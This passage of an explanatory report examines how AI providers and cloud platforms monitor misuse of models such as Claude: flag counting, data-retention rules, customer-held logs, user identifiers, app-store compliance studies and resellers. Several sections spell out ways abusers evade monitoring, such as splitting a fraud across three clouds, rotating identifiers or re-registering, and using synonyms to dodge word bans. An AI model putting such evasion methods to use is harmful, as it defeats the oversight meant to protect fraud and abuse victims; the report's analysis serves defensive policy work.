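Only 990 of the 50,985 flags, about 2%, are correct. If a reviewer needs two minutes per flag, checking them all takes about 1,700 hours, and reviewers spend 98% of that time reading the text of customers who did nothing wrong. A provider that suspended every flagged account would lose many innocent customers.

Rechecking the flags with another AI model, as Microsoft does with a sample, can remove most of the wrong ones. Suppose a slower, more careful model upholds 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. About 940 correct flags and 2,500 wrong ones would remain, so roughly 27% would be right, and reviewers would need about 115 hours to check them. The gain is this large only if the two models make different mistakes. If the first model wrongly flags a nurse's question about overdoses, the second may well uphold the flag.

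Counting flags by customer can help even more. If all 1,000 abusive requests come from one account that sends 2,000 requests in total, that account collects about 995 flags, whereas an innocent account of the same size collects about 10. A reviewer would easily notice the difference. But if the 10 million requests come from 1,000 accounts, each sending 10,000 requests, one of them abusive, every account collects about 51 flags instead of the normal 50. That difference is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between accounts.

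A router's account can look like the second case, because one dangerous user adds little to the total. The router or the app could count flags by user only if it runs a classifier itself or learns from the provider which requests were flagged.

### What happens after a flag

All three providers normally contact the customer before cutting it off. AWS emails the address on the account to ask how the customer is using Bedrock and whether that use complies with the rules. If the customer breaks the rules or doesn't reply, AWS may suspend its access to one model or to all of Bedrock. A customer could therefore lose access without knowing that AWS had asked, for example if the account email goes to a former employee.

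Google's staff may contact the customer for clarification. If the customer doesn't fix the problem, or the abuse is severe or recurring, Google may end the customer's access to the Agent Platform or to Google Cloud services more widely. A company that also keeps its website and customer records on Google Cloud could lose access to those too, which is far more serious than losing a model.

Microsoft emails the customer once its review confirms abuse. Customers usually get a chance to explain themselves or fix the problem, except in severe or recurring cases. Microsoft also expects them to take steps to prevent further abuse.

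Asking first makes sense if most flags are wrong. It also gives an app maker with one bad user time to remove that user. But if the account holder is the abuser, the email warns them, and they can open an account with another provider before the first one acts. Microsoft's exception for severe cases partly addresses this problem.

The three providers' monitoring pages describe what each provider "may" do but give no figures for how many customers it has questioned or suspended, so readers can't tell how often the providers act. Figures on how often customers successfully explained a flag would be just as useful, since they would show how often the classifiers were wrong in practice.

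### One customer on three clouds

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company that writes scam messages uses an ordinary Claude Opus model through accounts with AWS, Google and Microsoft. In a month, it sends 90 requests that a classifier would flag, 30 through each cloud. Suppose also that a provider writes to a customer only after 50 flags in a month.

| Company | What it has | What it lacks |
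|---|---|---|
| AWS | The account and perhaps 30 classifier scores | The text, once Claude has answered, and the other 60 requests |
| Google Cloud | The account and perhaps 30 scores | The other 60 requests |
| Microsoft | The account, the bill and the volume of use | Any role in reviewing what the customer asks Claude |
| Anthropic | 30 flagged texts from Foundry, with contact details | The text of the other 60 requests |

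Nobody reaches 50 flags, although the customer has sent 90 requests that should be flagged. If the customer has zero data retention on Foundry, Anthropic doesn't keep even the text of its 30 requests.

Anthropic is in the best position to connect a customer's accounts on different clouds, because the customer has agreed to its terms on each one. But it would have to notice that three accounts belong to one business, and a scammer can register each under a different name. Anthropic can easily connect the accounts of cyber programme members, because each member links its cloud accounts to a single Anthropic organisation, though a scammer has no reason to apply to the programme.

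A careful customer can also split a fraud across cloud platforms so that no single request deserves a flag. It might ask Claude on Bedrock to translate a polite letter about an unpaid bill, ask Claude on Google Cloud to write code that fills in names from a spreadsheet, and ask Claude on Foundry to design a payment page. Each request looks like office work, and the fraud is visible only to someone who sees all three, so lowering the threshold for flags wouldn't help.

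### Claude in the customer's own data centre

Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced on 2 December that customers can run Claude inside their own data centres. The service uses AWS AI Factories, in which the customer supplies the building, power and cooling, and AWS installs and operates the machines. *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Amazon's claim that nobody has offered Claude models this way before. Customers reach Claude through Bedrock, and an installation can serve one customer or a group it chooses, such as several agencies of one government.

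AWS could in principle keep a copy of the text wherever else it runs Claude, but the hardware for local deployments is meant to prevent that. AWS says its security system, Nitro, is designed so that nobody, "including AWS", can access sensitive workloads. Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, reports that the newest version keeps prompts, answers and uploaded files from both AWS and the model's developer. Amazon has said that this isolation is one reason Anthropic agreed to the arrangement. Anthropic may care more here about keeping its model from AWS and the customer than about monitoring, but the isolation affects monitoring too.

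For abuse monitoring, such an installation may resemble an open-weight model on a private server. But AWS operates the machines, so it can presumably stop serving a customer that breaks its contract, and the model keeps the refusals that Anthropic trained into it. A classifier could also run inside the installation, blocking requests there and sending out only a score, but AWS's product page doesn't mention one. Without one, AWS or Anthropic would learn of a violation only if the customer or an outsider reported it.

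Much of the demand for these installations comes from organisations with good reasons for secrecy. One of AWS's examples is Forlex, a Brazilian company that makes software for law firms, which often have to keep clients' documents in their own data centres. If a lawyer used the software to draft forged evidence, AWS and Anthropic could not see the request, and Forlex, itself an intermediary, could see it only if the law firm allowed it.

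## Who should hold the records needed to detect misuse?

AWS can run Claude Opus 4.8 without storing customers' text because Anthropic doesn't require storage for that model. Anthropic does require it for its strongest models, and since June 2026 customers, cloud providers and developers have disagreed about whose computers should hold the text and who may read it.

These are the Covered Models, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes as a substantial step up in capability from earlier generations, with elevated risk if people misuse them. The first were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic has since added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each.

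### Anthropic's 30-day rule

From 9 June, Anthropic required every platform that offered these models to keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The rule affected businesses with zero data retention, but not people on Anthropic's consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

Bedrock customers faced the biggest change. In April, AWS was still promising them that no person would review their text and that it wouldn't store it or share it with developers. To use Fable 5 in June, they had to turn on the `provider_data_share` setting, and AWS warned that their data would then "leave AWS's data and security boundary". AWS withdrew both models three days later because of a US export-control directive. Fable 5 still needed the same setting when it returned to Bedrock in early July, according to Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026).

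### Why one request isn't enough

Anthropic argues for the rule on the grounds that some misuse shows only across many requests. Someone whose request Claude refuses can send hundreds of slightly different versions in the hope that one works, and each version looks like a single odd question. Larger operations spread their work over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also mentions stolen logins, since a thief using a bank employee's account is hard to spot without a record of how that account is normally used.

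OpenAI agrees about the problem. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*).

Linking a customer's requests can reduce false alarms. As a made-up example, suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, and one of them is planning a break-in and asks three kinds of question on three different days. Each kind is ordinary enough that 2% of innocent customers ask it too. A system that flagged only one kind would catch the attacker along with about 2,000 innocent customers. If innocent customers asked the three kinds independently, a system that linked requests and flagged only customers who asked all three would catch the attacker and, on average, 0.8 innocent customers (100,000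 × 0.02³).

But the questions aren't independent, because professional network defenders ask all of them. If 100 customers do this work, the system flags about 101 accounts. That is still a twentieth of the original number, but someone has to tell the attacker from the professionals, which requires either the text or a good knowledge of the customer.

Classifier scores can't replace the text here, because they are all low when each request looks harmless on its own. Even 30 days of text would cover only part of a three-month operation at a time.

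In an August risk report that Axios quoted, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt similar rules, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

### How Bedrock's settings enforce the rule

Bedrock has a data retention setting with four main modes, which AWS ranks from least to most permissive:

| Mode | What the customer allows |
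|---|---|
| `none` | AWS stores nothing |
| `default` | AWS follows each model's own policy, which may include storing text to detect abuse |
| `aws_review` | AWS stores text, and its staff may read it if the developer requires human review |
| `provider_data_share` | AWS may also share text with the developer, although it no longer does |

Each model has a list of supported modes. Fable 5's list starts at `aws_review`, so customers on `none` or `default` can't use the model. Opus 4.8 supports all four modes.

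A customer can choose a mode for its whole account or for a single project, and the project's mode takes priority. A hospital could set its account to `none` and its software team's project to `aws_review`. The team could then use Fable in that project, while patient records handled elsewhere in the account would not be stored. The hospital would have to repeat the setting in each AWS Region (a geographical group of data centres) where the team wanted to work.

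Apps that run on a customer's Bedrock account can't override AWS's retention setting. In *Bedrock*, a thread on the forum of the coding app Cursor, Raman_Varma reported an error from Fable 5. Cursor's staff replied that the app sends no retention setting of its own and can't override AWS's.

AWS's software refuses the request, so a customer can't break this rule even by accident, whereas most of Anthropic's other rules depend on customers reading them and choosing to comply. Few usage policy rules could be enforced this way. Software can check whether an account allows storage, but no account setting shows whether a doctor reviewed a piece of medical advice before the patient received it.

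Exemptions use the same mechanism. AWS considers them for each account and model, in coordination with the developer. When it approves one, it adds `none` to the modes that the model accepts for that account.

### What regulated firms and security analysts objected to

In June, Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at the analyst firm Securosis, argued that AWS had broken its deal with Bedrock customers. They had paid for a neutral intermediary between themselves and the developers, and now one developer, Anthropic, could read their text. This made Anthropic a sub-processor, a company that handles personal data for one of a firm's suppliers. A European firm would have to amend its contracts, update its published list of sub-processors and review its legal basis for each use.

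Farris also worried about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold, even abroad. AWS is American, so Bedrock customers already faced that risk, but sharing data with Anthropic added a second company that could receive such a demand.

InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quoted a commenter who could legally share patient data only with companies that had signed a business associate agreement, a contract that US health privacy law requires. The commenter's organisation had one with AWS but not with Anthropic. A German commenter called the data-sharing requirement "a deal breaker". Both commenters were anonymous, but Anthropic has since acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention.

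Critics also objected to how AWS introduced the setting. It launched with the models, so security teams had no time to prepare, and anyone with the right key could change it for a whole account with one command. Farris pointed out that AWS's launch post included ready-made code for turning sharing on, while the instructions for blocking it came later and without an announcement. AWS has since advised customers to give Fable its own project.

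Anthropic replied mainly with promises about how it would treat the text. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* said that Anthropic's staff couldn't read stored conversations by default, that only a small set of approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and that a log the reviewers couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic has also ruled out training on business customers' data without permission. These promises reassure a firm that fears careless handling, but they don't help a hospital that isn't allowed to give the data to another company at all.

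### Review by the cloud provider

On 5 July, Bedrock still required `provider_data_share`. When AWS began selling Fable 5.1 on 1 September, customers needed only `aws_review`, under which AWS would store the text, have its own staff review it, and send nothing to Anthropic. IT Brief Australia described the mode as new that month.

This solves the hospital's contract problem, because AWS already handles its data under an agreement that covers patients' records. But it doesn't restore the April promise, since AWS employees may now read text that nobody could read before.

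The change also weakens the case for the original rule. Anthropic wanted to connect activity across accounts, but if AWS doesn't share the Bedrock records, Anthropic can't link them to activity elsewhere. AWS can still look for patterns across its own customers.

### Storage in the customer's own account

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, under which customers keep their prompts and answers on infrastructure they control while OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across them. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the text on its own machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions, if the systems find a risk, OpenAI's staff learn the type of activity and its severity but don't see the text. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to start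 the rollout in September.

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. It says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider globally important to the financial system, so the work must have started well before OpenAI's preview. Competition with OpenAI may still have sped it up.

In a full EFS setup, a request goes through these steps:

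1. Claude answers, and the prompt and answer go into storage in the customer's own cloud account. The customer encrypts them with its own keys and decides who can open them.
2. An automated system reads a rolling window of this traffic, looking for patterns such as signs of a stolen login or attempts to develop cyber weapons.
3. If it finds one, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or answers.
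4. The customer's security team looks up the conversations in its own storage, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic.

The last step comes from *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the text. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers who use their own storage pay their cloud provider for that storage.

In Anthropic's announcement, Wells Fargo praised an arrangement on Anthropic's own platform in which the bank keeps custody of the data and Anthropic runs the detection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* names the bank's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, as a supporter of the system. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that on Bedrock and on Google-managed Claude,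 the cloud provider runs the detection and the data never leaves its environment.

Google has done something similar with one of its own models, a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cybersecurity restrictions. Google Cloud keeps the logs inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days, and its contract gives it no right to have people review them. Under a separate clause, Google's staff may still read flagged prompts from smaller customers on its standard online terms.

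Customer-held storage is not the same as zero retention, although Anthropic said EFS offers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)" (quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Popular AI (2026) had already objected in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, when only a Reuters report of the plan existed, that moving a mandatory copy doesn't abolish it. A law firm that used to have no record of its prompts now has a month of them, which a hacker could steal or an opponent in a lawsuit could demand. The extra copy probably matters much less to a bank that has to keep extensive records anyway.

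### What the documents say now

AWS and Anthropic still describe data sharing on Bedrock differently. As of 7 November, Anthropic's terms allowed it to keep and review inputs and outputs from Covered Models, including when customers use them through a cloud platform. As of 23 November, AWS said it "does not share your content with model providers today". Most likely, Anthropic's terms give it a right that it currently has no way to exercise on Bedrock.

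The right could matter again if AWS resumed sharing. Customers who turned on `provider_data_share` in June can keep using Fable without changing anything, and AWS says it doesn't currently use the permission this mode grants. A customer who would object to sharing should still move to `aws_review`, as AWS recommends.

As of 23 November, Google Cloud said that customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "must enable sharing this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring", and that both Google and the developers run automated tools on logged text. Yet in July, Anthropic said that retained data on Google's platform stays in Google's cloud. Farris suggested in June that two similarly contradictory statements about AWS could both be true if Anthropic read the text in the cloud provider's storage. Google's arrangement may work the same way. Google's sharing requirement names only version 5 of each model,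 so a customer using Fable 5.2 would have to ask whether it applies.

### After 31 December

Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal work while they waited for EFS. On Bedrock, this exemption lasts until 31 December 2026. AWS says it will then keep all of these customers' Fable traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. It plans to offer customers the option of using their own storage and encryption keys.

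Anthropic opened a public beta of the customer-held system on 23 November to eligible customers on its own platform, Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS and Google Cloud. A bank on Bedrock that gets into the beta has only a few weeks to set up its own storage before the exemption ends. Microsoft Foundry doesn't have EFS yet, and Anthropic describes the exemption there only as available "for a limited time". Anthropic can also withdraw the exemption from any customer, including in response to misuse.

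### If the customer is the abuser

The choice of who holds the text affects who can investigate and what they can do:

| Who holds the text | Who looks for patterns | Who reads flagged text | Who can act | If the customer is the abuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Fable on Anthropic's own platform) | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic | Anthropic can read the evidence and cut the customer off |
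| Cloud provider (Fable on Bedrock) | AWS | AWS staff | AWS, or Anthropic if it finds out | AWS can read the evidence and cut the customer off |
| Customer (EFS) | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer's security team | The customer against its users, the provider against the customer | The abuser receives the alert and controls the evidence |
| Nobody (Opus 4.8 on Bedrock) | AWS, from classifier scores only | Nobody | AWS | AWS has no text to examine |

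Customer-held records work best when the misuse comes from a rogue employee or someone using a stolen login, because the customer is then a victim and wants to know about it. The customer can also judge an alert better than an outsider could, because it knows which of its staff test its networks as part of their job and whether anyone asked them to run a test that week.

The same design is much weaker when the customer is a fraudulent company. Anthropic's announcement describes flags going to the customer and doesn't mention a separate signal to Anthropic. If there is none, only the fraudster gets a warning. The fraudster could also delete the records, although the provider might notice that it had answered far more requests than were stored.

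OpenAI's design deals with this better because OpenAI gets its own signal and can cut the customer off. But it would have to decide based only on a category and a severity rating, and flags for rare abuse are often wrong. An innocent customer can clear itself by sharing the conversations, though a law firm might be unable to share privileged documents, and its refusal would look just like a fraudster's. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists appeals among the unsolved problems of such systems.

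For now, the main protection is that Anthropic and its cloud partners decide which customers are eligible for these arrangements. A scammer who opens a new account gets the ordinary rule, under which the provider holds the text. That should keep out most outright frauds, but it protects less against misuse through honest companies that resell Claude, because Anthropic hasn't checked their customers.

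The temporary exemption mostly excludes such companies because it covers internal use. Anthropic can agree to terms that extend the exemption to the business customers of a product built on Claude, and it is working to support more of these products under EFS. Cognition, which sells an AI software engineer, welcomed EFS partly because its customers' data and identities would "never leave our side". If a customer misused the product, Anthropic would be relying on Cognition to investigate one of its own paying customers.

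## What must a company that builds on a model enforce itself?

Many wrappers, like Cognition, know who their users are, while the model's developer does not. The developer therefore relies on the wrapper to apply any rule that depends on a user's age, identity or purpose.

The maker of a tutoring app may know that a student is sixteen and wants help with homework, while the model's developer sees one account shared by thousands of students. OpenAI has an ID check for organisations that use its API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, but an analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) pointed out that it verifies the organisation and not each user. The text of a conversation is also weak evidence of who the user is. A question about the lethal dose of a painkiller could come from a nurse or from a suicidal teenager,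 but a hospital's app can tell them apart because only staff can log in.

Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* argues that a company that builds on a model is "best positioned" to handle its product's risks because it controls the product's design, its user base and the content that passes through it. Anthropic benefits from this view, which leaves the work to other companies, but the view seems right for age and purpose. It is less convincing for nerve-agent chemistry, because a small maker of homework software has no reason to recognise it, while Anthropic can look for it across many apps at once.

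### What developers ask for

Anthropic's Usage Policy and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover similar topics. Both companies also have guidance for products that minors use, including OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance*.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users they are talking to an AI | Required at the start of each chat or in the product's interface | AI may not claim professional credentials; minors should get age-appropriate explanations |
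| Minors | Safeguards such as age checks, filters and monitoring | "Reasonable steps" to keep content safe, with age checks where appropriate |
| Professional advice to an individual | A qualified person reviews it first | A licensed professional has "appropriate involvement" |
| Decisions about jobs, housing, credit and the like | A qualified person reviews them first | A human reviews high-stakes actions |
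| Agents, which act through tools or websites | Whoever builds or deploys the agent answers for what it does | An app must stop its agent when OpenAI's monitor blocks it |

The disclosure rule takes little work to follow, and a developer can check compliance by opening the app. Human review takes far more work. Anthropic lets an app explain how a drug works without review, but requires review before the app tells a particular patient to lower the dose. Suppose a symptom checker gives 10,000 people a day individual advice, and a clinician needs three minutes to review each answer. That takes 500 hours a day, or more than 60 clinicians working eight-hour shifts, so the rule is close to a ban for a free app. OpenAI's "appropriate involvement" might allow something lighter, such as a doctor who designs the questions and checks a sample of answers, but the policy doesn't define the term.

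Anthropic's consumer apps are for adults only, but its *Updating our Usage Policy* allowed other companies to build Claude into products for minors, such as tutoring and test preparation, if they add safeguards. Children can therefore use Claude within the rules only through another company's product, and that company must supply the safeguards.

These duties are less strict than they appear. Anthropic says organisations "should" adopt the safeguards and promises periodic audits, but it threatens suspension only if a company ignores a request to adopt them or keeps a high violation rate. OpenAI reserves the right to audit and may warn a company before cutting off its access.

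OpenAI also tells companies not to process the personal data of children under 13 without zero data retention. That protects the children's privacy, but the company may then hold the only record of their conversations. A company may also hold the only record when it uses ordinary Claude models on Bedrock, because neither AWS nor Anthropic keeps the text. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that Bedrock customers store prompts and answers for their own checks.

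A company that builds an agent on a model often controls the agent's actions as well as the records. If a shop's agent has queued two hundred mistaken refunds, OpenAI can refuse to produce the next instruction, but only the shop can cancel the queue. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* therefore says an app that receives a block should stop all further actions in that conversation, not retry automatically, and preserve its records. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the app should also compare each proposed action with the approved scope, pause risky ones for a person to review, and block every action if the review system is down.

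### One abuser among 50,000 users

Model developers can tell apart the people using a wrapper's account if the wrapper sends an end-user identifier, a string that stays the same for the same person across requests. OpenAI calls it a safety identifier and suggests hashing an email address or username (scrambling it in a way that is hard to reverse) so that OpenAI doesn't learn the person's name. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. Anthropic also leaves them optional.

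Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) describes how the web-hosting company's router forwards one identifier to whichever provider answers the request, including when Claude runs on Bedrock or Google Cloud. An ordinary Claude request on Bedrock sends that identifier to AWS, though, and AWS's published response to abuse is to email the account holder.

Suppose an app has 50,000 users who each send ten requests a day, and one of them uses all ten to ask for help with a toxin. The developer runs the hypothetical classifier described earlier, which catches 99% of abusive requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones.

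Without identifiers, the model developer sees about 2,510 flags from the account instead of the usual 2,500. The total varies by about 50 from day to day by chance, so the abuser's 10 extra flags don't stand out. If the requests are serious enough to be noticed, OpenAI can act only against the whole organisation. Its process for dangerous biology and chemistry starts with errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. The app's maker therefore usually has a week to find one user among 3.5 million requests, which it can't do if it kept no logs. If it fails, the other 49,999 users also lose the service.

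With user identifiers, the developer can count flags per person. The abuser collects about ten in a day, and nearly everyone else collects none. If the developer acts when a person reaches three flags, it catches the abuser and, on average, less than one innocent user, provided that the classifier's mistakes are independent. They wouldn't be independent for a toxicology student, whose ordinary coursework could trigger the classifier all day. But somebody can check a list of two or three people, and OpenAI can block one identifier while the rest of the app keeps working.

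How well the block works depends on the app's sign-up process. A person who registers again with another email address gets a new identifier, and OpenAI tells apps to prevent this. Apps that don't require a login can send a session ID instead, but an abuser may then need only a new session to avoid the block. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises apps to require registration and notes that asking for a credit card or ID lowers the risk further. Each of these steps also drives away some legitimate users, and children usually have neither a credit card nor an ID.

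Under the general safety checks, a mistaken block is hard to undo because OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an identifier. The app could give the toxicology student a new one, but an abuser would want the same thing. Under the cybersecurity checks, by contrast, OpenAI may suspend a single user temporarily, after human review and warnings, and the app can ask support to restore access sooner.

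User identifiers are also reliable only if the wrapper is honest. A company that runs scams could attach a new identifier to every message, so that none ever collected two flags. It would gain little, because OpenAI can still count flags for the whole organisation. Identifiers work best for honest wrappers with a few bad users. These wrappers have a good reason to send them, since doing so protects them from losing access to the model because of those users.

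### Do apps follow the rules?

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, that follow their own instructions. Some GPTs have Actions, which connect them to outside services. Researchers can search the store and talk to the GPTs, which they can't easily do with thousands of separate commercial apps.

In the most recent large study, *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) collected 6,233 medical GPTs in January 2026 and examined 1,500 of them: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle and 250 from the bottom. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions, then scored the risk that it broke OpenAI's rules on health advice, scams, privacy or illegal activity. It scored 49.8% of them above the study's cutoff. The share was 54.3% in the most popular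 group and 33.6% in the least popular.

The 49.8% figure overstates how common violations are among the store's medical GPTs, because the sample leans heavily towards popular ones. If the two smaller groups are representative of everything outside the top 1,000, the share among all 6,233 is between 37% and 49%.

A bigger problem with the method is that the judge scored how the GPTs advertised themselves, not what they told patients. The researchers also had to turn OpenAI's vague wording into concrete criteria, and they set the cut-off with an algorithm that would split the scores into two groups even if every GPT complied. Human reviewers agreed with the judge about nine times in ten, but they used the same criteria. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the judge applied the criteria consistently, and much weaker evidence that OpenAI would find half of these GPTs in violation.

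The researchers also gave the GPTs a diagnostic question from a medical exam. Five scored zero for accuracy because they declined to answer, saying they couldn't give medical advice. The GPTs that were most careful about the rule therefore got the lowest scores. Users' ratings don't help either, since they had almost no correlation with accuracy among the 1,000 most popular GPTs.

A wider study, *GPTracker* by Shen, Shen and colleagues, found far less misuse. It gathered 755,297 GPTs over eight months and used AI scoring with human review to identify 2,051 misused ones (0.3%) in ten forbidden scenarios. This is probably an undercount, because the study recorded only 28,464 conversation flows. Even so, much of the gap between 0.3% and 49.8% must come from what each study counted. Few GPTs are built to do something forbidden, but many medical GPTs offer the kind of personal advice that OpenAI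 allows only with a professional involved.

*Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025) tested 782 GPTs for romance, cybersecurity and academic work, using an automated system that had been checked against human-labelled examples. The researchers reported the non-compliant GPTs to OpenAI. They also traced some violations to behaviour inherited from the underlying models. Companies that build on a model can filter such behaviour, but the model's developer is better placed to fix it.

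Privacy rules are easier to test because a program can check whether a link works. OpenAI requires GPTs that use third-party services to link to a privacy policy, but *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) reports that OpenAI doesn't review what the policy contains. It found working links for 92 of 109 outside domains, and one GPT still had a placeholder address. Ogundoyin and colleagues found accessible policies for only 73 of the 170 medical GPTs with Actions. Even a working link may lead to an inadequate policy. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) compared the data that Actions collected with what their policies disclosed, and found clear disclosure in only 5.8% of cases. Some Actions collected passwords, which OpenAI prohibits.

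All of these GPTs run inside ChatGPT, where OpenAI has the text and the user's account and can remove the GPT. Apps built on the API are harder for outsiders to examine, and the model developer knows less about their users. The closest evidence on these apps is the study of 45 open-source projects described earlier, which found potential violations in 25.

### Developers' own directories

In early 2022, OpenAI vetted apps that used its API through an "App Review" process, according to the changelog in its usage policies. That October, it stopped making developers wait for approval, and in November it dropped registration and switched to monitoring. It now requires prior approval again for services that give others direct access to its models, such as routers, and for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses. An ordinary app doesn't need approval just because it uses OpenAI's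 models.

Apps listed inside ChatGPT are different because OpenAI runs the directory. Under OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), a publisher promises that its app follows the rules, and OpenAI may test, refuse or remove the app at any time for any reason, though the publisher can appeal. But OpenAI accepts no duty to monitor apps, and the publisher is solely responsible for its app. OpenAI tells users that it hasn't verified third-party apps and that using them is at their own risk. Users can report a GPT that breaks the rules, and OpenAI can remove it without notice.

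Some of the directory's rules are simple enough for reviewers to enforce by testing apps. For example, apps may not move money or handle payment card data, and a reviewer can find a payment button more easily than they can detect a dishonest publisher. Anthropic has directories too, and software listed there must follow its Software Directory Policy as well as its Usage Policy.

### Warnings, shutdowns and companion chatbots

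App makers have posted on OpenAI's developer forum about what enforcement looks like. Their posts give only their side, and OpenAI's reasons appear in them mainly as the type of violation.

In *API Policy Violation Warning*, the maker of an app with thousands of public users received a warning. The app checked some content but didn't send every message through OpenAI's free moderation tool, because that slowed it down. The warning persuaded the maker to plan to check everything and ban repeat offenders, but the maker worried that the fix would take more than 14 days and that OpenAI would close the account first. Another user suggested sending an identifier with each request.

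In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a registered company that had lost its OpenAI account suspected that somebody had stolen one of its keys. It said that OpenAI ignored its questions after a first warning in April, then rejected its appeal with a standard reply that didn't explain what OpenAI had found. OpenAI has reason to act fast on child abuse and to say little about how it detects it, but an innocent company can't trace the misuse of a stolen key without some detail. If the company had sent identifiers with all its genuine requests, it could at least have pointed out that any requests from a thief lacked them.

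A third developer, in *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, objected that the model answers a user's questions and OpenAI then punishes the app's owner because the questions form a pattern. The developer thought the model should refuse the user instead. That would be fairer when a single request is clearly dangerous, but it doesn't help when each request looks harmless on its own. OpenAI has since addressed part of the complaint by letting apps route warnings about a particular identifier to their own support staff.

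Companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners, are a harder case. In 2024, OpenAI banned GPTs for romantic relationships, but *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) used a simple search and found several tagged "girlfriend". The study also noted that builders could use synonyms to get around a ban on particular words.

OpenAI's current usage policies have no general ban on romantic chatbots for adults, but they prohibit sexual or violent roleplay involving minors. Anthropic prohibits erotic chats for users of any age. A companion app built on Claude therefore has to monitor conversations for erotic content, and Anthropic's classifiers can help with this when Anthropic runs the model. A companion app built on OpenAI's models has to monitor conversations and also know its users' ages.

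Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) reports that in March OpenAI released ready-made policies that app makers can use to protect teenagers, including one on romantic or violent roleplay, and described them as a starting point. But to apply them only to teenagers, an app has to know or guess which users are teenagers. OpenAI asks for age checks only where the law requires them or they are "otherwise appropriate", so the decision often falls to app makers, who may lose paying customers by checking. Lawsuits over companion chatbots have made that decision riskier.

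## What happens when access is resold without permission?

A developer can warn a companion app, and cut it off if the warning fails, because it knows which account the app uses. It can't easily do that to a seller it doesn't know about. Claude and its rivals reach people through several kinds of seller:

| Seller | Whose account reaches the model | What the developer can do about abuse |
|---|---|---|
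| Authorised reseller, such as Carahsoft | The reseller's or its client's, with the developer's approval | Enforce its contract |
| Router, such as OpenRouter | The router's | Ask the router to cut off a customer |
| Proxy that pools accounts | Many accounts, often under false names | Ban the accounts it finds |
| Seller of stolen credentials | An innocent customer's | Disable the stolen key, which also interrupts the customer |

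A router and a proxy can run much the same software and differ mainly in how much they disclose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow API" for a service that sells its own credits for well-known models, bypasses developers' regional limits and doesn't document where its access comes from. The paper doesn't count OpenRouter, which discloses where it sends requests.

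### What OpenRouter checks and passes on

OpenRouter's *Terms of Service*, updated on 31 August 2026, pass on developers' rules more explicitly than Anthropic's Bedrock terms do. Customers must require their own users to follow the terms of every model they use. OpenRouter may ask for evidence of compliance and suspend a customer that doesn't provide it. It may also suspend a customer at a developer's request. The customer then has to settle the matter with that developer, which may not know who the customer is.

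OpenRouter's own screening is narrow. It uses automated tools to look for known child sexual abuse material and malware, but accepts no duty to control what else customers send. It also uses a model to sort prompts by category for statistics such as its public rankings, but doesn't link the results to particular accounts. This protects privacy, but it means OpenRouter doesn't use the sorting to spot a customer who asks unusually often about toxic gas.

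OpenRouter stores prompts mainly for customers who opt in to logging. Those customers give it a permanent licence to use the text, including to sell it in anonymised form, so a careful company has a good reason to decline. Customers can also tell OpenRouter to use only providers that store nothing. If a customer declines logging and uses only those providers, there may be no copy of a harmful request an hour later.

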